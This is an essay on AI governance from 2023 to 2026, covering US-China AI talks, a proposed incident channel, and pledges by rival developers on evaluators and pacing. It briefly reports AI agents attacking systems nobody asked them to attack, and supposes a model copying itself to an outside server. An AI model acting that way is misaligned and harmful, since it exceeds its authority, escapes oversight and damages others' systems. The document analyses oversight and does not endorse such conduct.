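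On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits or timetable. Putin said that their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*). The leaders also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Leaders of rival states have been able to endorse that statement for 41 years partly because it does not require them to give up any weapons.

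### Which explanations fit the cases

An agreement's legal form explains little about how long it lasts. The Senate ratified the ABM and INF treaties by large majorities, and presidents later ended both without asking for its consent. In practice, a president can leave a treaty without a Senate vote, even though joining it may have required up to 67. Whether the Constitution allows this remains unsettled, and the Supreme Court declined to stop Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979. SALT II lasted for years without ratification, and the 1991 cuts lasted for decades without a joint text. Legal obligations can still help in small ways. Cifrino helped save the 1980 naval review by warning of a breach, which he could not have done if the review had been only an informal habit.

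Low visibility may have protected the naval reviews, since few voters knew about them and politicians could gain little by attacking them. But Bush announced the 1991 cuts on national television, and they lasted. China suspended the US-China maritime talks even though they were at least as obscure as the US-Soviet ones.

The Soviet and American navies had a strong interest in their agreement because their own sailors were at risk, but professional bodies cannot always be relied on to protect such agreements. In 1980 the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, and a lawyer argued for going. The ABM Treaty's permanent commission could settle disputes about radars, but it could not save the treaty once a president no longer wanted it. The people with the most at stake in an AI incident channel would include the companies' own security teams, who might value early warnings but have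 no authority over either government.

Continuing mutual benefit fits more of the cases. Both navies still wanted to avoid collisions, both militaries could do without their short-range weapons, and Reagan kept to SALT II while he thought it restrained the Soviet Union. The ABM and INF treaties ended after at least one party came to see them as a burden. Iran is the hardest case for this explanation. The deal was still restraining Iran's programme when Trump withdrew, and Perkovich attributes the decision to Trump's dislike of Obama and his belief that he could get better terms. Saying that Trump saw no benefit in the deal would make the explanation almost impossible to disprove, because the same could be said of any leader who leaves an agreement. It is more useful to ask whether the benefit is obvious enough for a new president from the other party to see it.

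An easy exit can make an agreement more fragile or help it last. The United States could leave the Iran deal with few consequences, at least at first, because it had kept its power to impose sanctions and Iran could do little in return. But an easy exit can also make an agreement less threatening to hawks. Reagan felt able to observe SALT II partly because he knew he could stop at any time.

An agreement is also more likely to last if its opponents must act to end it than if its supporters must act to keep it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice. By contrast, the Agreed Framework needed new funding every year, the Iran deal needed a fresh certification every 90 days, and New START needed a successor that nobody negotiated. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, but presidents who were determined to leave them did so anyway.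 Automatic renewal would therefore mainly keep an AI incident channel from lapsing under a president who had no strong view of it.

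## The US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to any limits on AI development. Since 2023 their leaders had promised talks, affirmed human control over nuclear weapons and approved an incident channel. American officials had announced an unwritten understanding on military AI.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Form | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
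| **Woodside, November 2023** | Promise of government talks | Each government's own statement | US chip controls, tightened a month earlier |
| **Geneva, May 2024** | One exchange of views | Each government's own statement | Chinese complaints about those controls |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Human control over nuclear use | Matching sentences in both statements | Chinese reluctance to endorse a similar text |
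| **Beijing, May 2026** | Promise of new talks | Summit outcome | American distrust of China |
| **Washington, September 2026** | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Summit outcome | Trump's dislike of new guardrails |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Human involvement in military AI decisions, and a promise of "joint guardrails" | Spoken remarks by American leaders | New US chip controls three days earlier |

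### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They announced no date, agenda or lead agency. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders were ready to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but no such pledge followed.

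Both governments supported general, non-binding texts on AI in this period. Two weeks before the Woodside summit, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. At the United Nations in 2024, China backed an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

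American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised technical risks and the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American export controls restricting China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

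The American side had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology restrictions, so the two delegations had little to bargain over. Biden could have loosened chip controls, the policy that hawks in Congress valued most, but he would have gained only more talks in return. The Chinese foreign ministry could safely repeat a grievance, but it had little control over other ministries and so could not promise much.

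In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint for military AI in Seoul, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and both governments announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. One possible reason Xi agreed to this in Lima is that he did not have to endorse the rest of the Seoul blueprint.

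The Lima understanding covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still act on a false warning from an AI missile-detection system. The understanding is also weak evidence of what either side intends, because it required neither to give anything up and neither can check that the other is complying. But it gave later leaders a sentence they could repeat or extend.

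### The change of mind in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments, and the United States refused to sign a declaration that China signed. In July the two governments published competing AI plans within days of each other. The American plan was about winning a race, while China published its plan alongside a proposal for a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

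When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they concentrated on a trade truce, but Xi also named AI as one of the fields in which the two countries could cooperate, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. The resistance to official talks in 2025 therefore seems to have come mainly from Washington.

That changed in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from general release. The model raised alarm about cyberattacks, which criminals could launch against both countries once similar models spread. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow reported.

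Mythos was probably not the only cause. The timing suggests it played a part, as does Bessent's choice of non-state actors as the first subject. It would also explain why the administration issued an executive order on advanced models at home, which it did not need to do to please Xi. But Trump was already trying to steady relations with China, and leaders who hold a summit want something to announce. Mythos may better explain why AI safety was on the agenda than why the two leaders wanted an agreement at all.

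### One dialogue with two names

The talks promised in May began in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. On 24 September, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). He mentioned the dialogue after discussing tariffs and new councils on trade and investment. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

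This arrangement differed from the one in Geneva. A vice premier has far more authority over other ministries than a department head at the foreign ministry. But China's commerce ministry also handles export controls, so its officials have a strong reason to raise chips in talks on AI.

Before his summit with Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His claim about China was hard to reconcile with The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted Trump's public position with the talks that his own officials had just held.

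The next day the US government announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump could approve both without contradicting himself, because neither restricts what an American company may build.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese name is the China-US AI Dialogue. Two months later, Trump said Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but Chinese state media still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's words.

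The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, could mislead people because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, not only for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A government can therefore attend without accepting that superintelligence is possible or dangerous, and neither government has said that the talks will cover a limit on superintelligence.

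### What the November meetings produced

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He said one aim was to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

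Six days later the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua did not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any new agreement on AI.

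The American account went further. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would seem to rule out an automatic defence that shoots down missiles in seconds. The second would allow such a defence, and would also let AI choose targets once a human had ordered the operation.

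Neither government put the military understanding in writing after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is broader than the Lima one because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. But it is weaker evidence of a shared commitment, because in Lima both governments published the same point. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

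Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. A person who has a few seconds to approve a recommendation has little control over the decision, even though a human is technically involved.

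At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen that week, he had promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. At the press conference he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

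Chinese officials could learn more from Trump's promise of guardrails than from his other remark, because he had rejected guardrails only two months earlier. But he could drop the promise as easily as he had made it.

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November as planned. The United Daily News article gave the date as 27 November and described preparations over the agenda and participants. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date, and there appears to be no public report that the meeting happened. In a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Abiri, the law professor who has criticised deregulation as a way to win the race, still described the meeting as due that month. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments may have met privately or postponed the meeting.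 The new chip controls are an obvious possible reason for a postponement, but there is no public evidence that they caused one.

### What the incident channel would need

Bessent wants a channel through which either government can promptly warn of a serious incident involving its models. As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

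The channel depends on reporting duties at home, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. California's AI safety law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. An AI agent could do great damage in another country within 15 days. The reports also go to state officials, who do not deal with Beijing. In China, rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But those rules cover cyber incidents in general, so a developer that noticed a model copying itself to an outside server might not be sure that they applied.

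The two governments would also need a threshold for alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers in one country record 1,000 incidents a year in which an AI agent does something unauthorised, and that 5 of these threaten the other country. If officials forward all 5 and a fifth of the harmless ones, the other side receives 204 alerts a year, of which only about 1 in 40 matters, and its staff would soon stop treating them as urgent. If officials forward 3 of the dangerous incidents and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the other side receives 13 alerts, of which nearly a quarter matter, but it never hears about the other 2 dangerous incidents.

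One way to ease this problem would be to send urgent alerts only for incidents that are spreading or out of control, and a regular summary of the rest. The summaries could go to a periodic review like the one the American and Soviet navies used for incidents at sea.

An AI alert channel would need someone on duty to read the alerts. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the American one has staff at all hours. It mostly handles routine messages, such as notices of missile launches, so its officers use the link regularly and do not have to learn it in an emergency. Staff on an AI channel would need to be able to judge a technical report as well as translate it. The US Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry, which manage the talks, would probably have to borrow such people from other agencies.

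Without permanent staff and regular use, the channel could disappear quietly. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for stalled requests. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced it with another dialogue, which soon lapsed.

Protecting sensitive information is harder. A useful warning would say when the incident began, which systems it could reach, and how to recognise and stop the attack. It would not have to reveal the model's design or training data. But if an AI agent were spreading through a flaw in widely used software, the sender would have to identify the flaw, and the receiver could exploit it before anyone fixed it. American officials might therefore hesitate to send a warning. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers have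 suspected that Chinese intelligence uses some of these reports. Chinese officials could have similar fears about American intelligence agencies. One solution would be to warn the software's maker first and give the other government only the means of blocking the attack.

A dishonest government could also attack the other country and then use the channel to report the attack as an accident. The content of the warning would help to expose this, because an honest sender would have no reason to withhold the information needed to stop the attack, while sharing it would defeat the purpose of a deliberate one. Officials should therefore treat a vague or late warning as weak evidence of an accident. They would still have to allow for honest confusion, since a company that has lost control of a model may not know where it is running.

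### Chips and safety talks

Chip controls took over the discussion in Geneva. China had at least as much to complain about in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would have obtained nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. New rules threatened both sources. China's commerce ministry said they violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

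The Chinese government still went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting, and on 24 November it extended a pause in its own restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. According to The Straits Times, Beijing was patient because Xi wants stable relations with Washington while purges continue at the top of the Communist Party and before a party congress in 2027 decides whether he gets a fourth term. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was waiting to see what Washington decided. Zhou did not treat one department's rule as proof of the president's intentions, which is the appropriate way to read a government whose politics are divided.

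In an editorial published on 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily supported dialogue but called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while it kept its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks to CNBC were consistent with Cui's view. He said that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition did not affect the military understanding.

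American specialists disagree about whether chip controls are compatible with cooperation on AI safety. Paul Triolo, a consultant who has followed Chinese technology policy for decades, has argued that the controls and talk of an AI race undermine the cooperation that safety requires. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours strict controls, partly because he thinks China cannot make enough good chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose centre has held unofficial talks on AI and security with American experts since 2019, is among the Chinese scholars who want the two governments to keep talking.

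The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. The export controls did not prevent a summit, which counts against the strongest form of Triolo's view. But Chinese officials have so far had to give up almost nothing for AI safety. If Washington asked them to open data centres to inspectors, they could reasonably ask for chips in return, and the controls would then conflict directly with cooperation on safety.

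Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has proposed a way around this, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would share methods where that helped both. Neither would have to trust the other or wait for a treaty. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods and Abiri's proposal to discuss duties before release both fit this idea well. If an American company learned a better test for dangerous cyber abilities from a Chinese one, it would benefit from using that test whatever happened to chip exports.

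Parallel safety works best for measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing. A developer has its own reasons to stop terrorists from using its model, but much less reason to delay a powerful model for six months if a rival may not delay. Sharing test methods does not solve that problem, though it could help indirectly. If both governments ran the same tests and saw the same alarming results, each would have more reason to believe that the other took the danger seriously.

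### Why opponents did not stop the talks

The support of both leaders mattered. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said the dialogue began at Trump's direction. Trump's approach has also influenced officials known as hawks. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, insisted on 1 December that the United States would keep a favourable balance of power in Asia, but said it was seeking "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) linked Colby's more measured tone to Trump's personal diplomacy.

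Even when a president supports an agreement, officials still have to settle the details. Beijing disclosed after the September summit that the two militaries have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. According to The Korea Times, progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree. The AI incident channel is about as modest as the memorandum, so similar disagreements could slow it once officials have to write down who must report what.

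The talks needed no Senate vote and set no limits on development, which helps explain why opponents could not block them. But both things were also true in 2024, when the talks stopped after a single meeting, so they do not explain why the two governments returned to the talks in 2026.

Since Geneva, the alarm about cyberattacks had also given both governments a common danger, and the talks had moved from diplomats to the Treasury and a vice premier. Bessent's reputation may have helped. According to WGCU, he is more hawkish on chips than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling them to China. Bessent has played down the difference, but sceptics who trust him on chips have some reason to think he would not sign an AI deal that favoured China. Trump and Xi had also made a trade truce that both wanted to protect. These changes came close together, so it is impossible to tell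 from one case which mattered most.

The talks may also have met little resistance because they required so little. Events in November support this view. After the Republican losses in the midterm elections and reports linking Nvidia's chief executive to an alleged Chinese spy, hawks in Washington concentrated on chips and got tighter rules. Nobody had to choose between those rules and the talks, since the talks had included no promise of chips for China. The rules may even have made the talks easier for hawks to tolerate, as a concession on a separate issue would, although there is no evidence that Trump offered the rules for that purpose.

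This explanation does not account for the small requests that failed. Washington would not hold official talks on AI safety in 2025, though they would have required no more of it than they did a year later. Modest demands therefore seem to have been necessary but not sufficient, and the cyber threat and the truce probably provided the other necessary conditions. The governments also achieved little. They have publicly confirmed one round of AI talks since Trump returned to office, the same number as under Biden.

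Relying on two leaders and a trade truce is also risky. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a fight over tariffs or chips could end it even if both governments still wanted warnings about AI accidents.

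## Understandings between rival AI developers

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had not publicly agreed on any limit to how fast they improve their models. They had taken less demanding steps together, which vary widely in what they commit each company to do.

| Kind of step | Main example | What a company commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared information** | Frontier Model Forum | Warning other members about certain threats and weaknesses |
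| **Tests of each other's models** | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Giving a rival access for one round of tests |
| **Matched pledges** | Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Keeping its own promise, which it can withdraw |
| **Calls for law** | Proposals of 30 November 2026 | Nothing until a legislature acts |

### Sharing warnings and testing rival models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a member can gain from the exchange even if it distrusts the others' motives. The agreement does not require members to delay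 a model, and outsiders see little of what members tell each other.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but thought OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

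Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, accusing it of breaking the terms of use. Anthropic still allowed access for safety testing, so that work could continue during the commercial dispute. But the companies were testing models that customers could already use. Testing before release would be more useful but harder to arrange, because it would show a rival an unreleased model.

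### Why a company that slows alone may lose ground

A company that delays a model gives its customers time to move to a competitor, and may lose researchers who want to work on the best systems. If its rivals carry on, the delay may make the world little safer. A six-week delay would also halve a three-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

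Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its best-known promise, a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The policy that replaced the pledge in February 2026 envisages a delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy also says that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace.

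That argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on, but it makes the promise less useful to those rivals. Anthropic judges both its own lead and the risk, so a rival cannot predict when the company would stop. The change also showed that a developer can withdraw a voluntary pledge just as it becomes hard to keep.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when Anthropic is ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying ahead also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Recruits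 may also praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

### What the staff asked for in July

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

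The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI work, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new controls would not become excessive. John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in.

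Schulman also said that the letter helped create common knowledge, meaning that people at each company know that people at the others share their concern. The letter could also reassure a chief executive who fears that researchers would leave if the company slowed down. It is some evidence that many would accept a slowdown, though signing a letter is much easier than giving up a project.

Not all the companies followed their senior staff. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing. Although Zhao had signed, Meta declined to comment. Google did not immediately respond.

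### Four chief figures, one firm promise

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because in several incidents that summer AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted developers to use an extra year or two to make models safer before they reached critical levels of capability.

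Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step and said that companies would need government support for some parts of the second.

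Three rivals answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Only Altman added a specific promise. He said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. His idea is much weaker than Amodei's, because withholding a model from customers would reduce misuse but do little to stop a company from using the model privately to build a more powerful one.

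None of the four named a speed or a date. Their statements made it easier for each to defend caution at home, but gave none of them a clear way to tell whether another had broken its word.

### What evaluators can see inside Anthropic

Companies already publish long reports on the risks of their models. Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) welcomed this line as support for her view that a long report is not necessarily complete. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the reports are complete and whether staff follow the practices described in them.

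Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, received company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information. METR is in the third, where evaluators have similar publishing rights and access like that of employees.

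METR's staff cannot see customer data, privileged legal material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic protects the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially. The six evaluators also do not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

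These rules ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has obstructed inspections between states. If METR had people inside two rival companies, it could judge both by the same standard without passing either one's secrets to the other. But when Anthropic removes a passage from a report, METR can only say publicly that it disagrees. Readers then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the passage.

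The evaluators are also not fully independent, because each company chooses its own. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open to the evaluators' terms. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose the limits on access. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. He still thinks letting evaluators in is useful.

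### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary text, which the president called corporate "self-policing". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unwanted hacking, to have an internal team check those controls, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

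The accord has more members than the earlier pledges, but they commit to less. The promised "external auditor or evaluator" could be a visiting firm with much less access than METR has at Anthropic. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while meeting very different standards. None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI.

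The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These meetings could become the most valuable part of the accord, since they give rivals a regular place to compare practices. Like the incident channel with China, the accord left companies free to build what they wanted, so Trump could sign it despite his dislike of limits.

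### What Anthropic proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress was unsatisfactory. The company had also put off the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

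Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for part of the lost time.

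He asked Congress for a law based on five principles:

- Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more powerful new model to help build its successors.
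- A regulator would set levels of capability beyond which companies could not train or release models without suitable safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better successor without human involvement. Amodei wants it to last 60 to 90 days at first, with exceptions for safety work, and he wants a regulator to be able to extend it. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself.

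Such a rule has little effect while people do most of the work, but a large one if AI does. If, hypothetically, each model took 180 days to build with its predecessor's help, a company could produce about two generations a year without a wait and about 1.5 with a 60-day wait. If automation cut the build time to 10 days, the company could produce about 36 a year without a wait, 15 with Anthropic's 14-day wait and 5 with a 60-day wait. The real effect would be smaller because a company could keep using older models during the wait.

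### What OpenAI proposed the same day

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Society could raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

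To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it processes in short pieces called tokens. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

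Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One reason can be that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, so that the sum of ln p is −2,600 for both. If the first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,000, their perplexities are e², or about 7.4, and e^2.6, or about 13.5, although they predict the passage equally well.

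Rivals could solve this by using the same text and measuring the error per character. A harder problem is that developers train models further after the models have learned to predict text. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, so a limit based mainly on prediction could miss the abilities that matter most. This is presumably one reason OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations.

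Both companies now prefer capability thresholds to a fixed speed, but they differ on enforcement. Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block a model. Altman and Brockman call for shared standards but don't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke them. They say they want rivals to adopt the same standards because OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful.

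### Which steps outsiders can check

| Step | Position by early December 2026 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| **METR staff inside Anthropic** | In place since October | METR's published findings, apart from removed passages |
| **Evaluators inside OpenAI** | Promised in September, with publication terms in dispute in October | Little until evaluators publish |
| **White House accord** | Signed, with each company responsible for its own part | Whether a company names an auditor and a board committee |
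| **OpenAI's September pause** | Carried out, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's own statements |
| **Anthropic's delay to pretraining** | Under way, according to Anthropic | A similar statement in its share prospectus, but not the dates |
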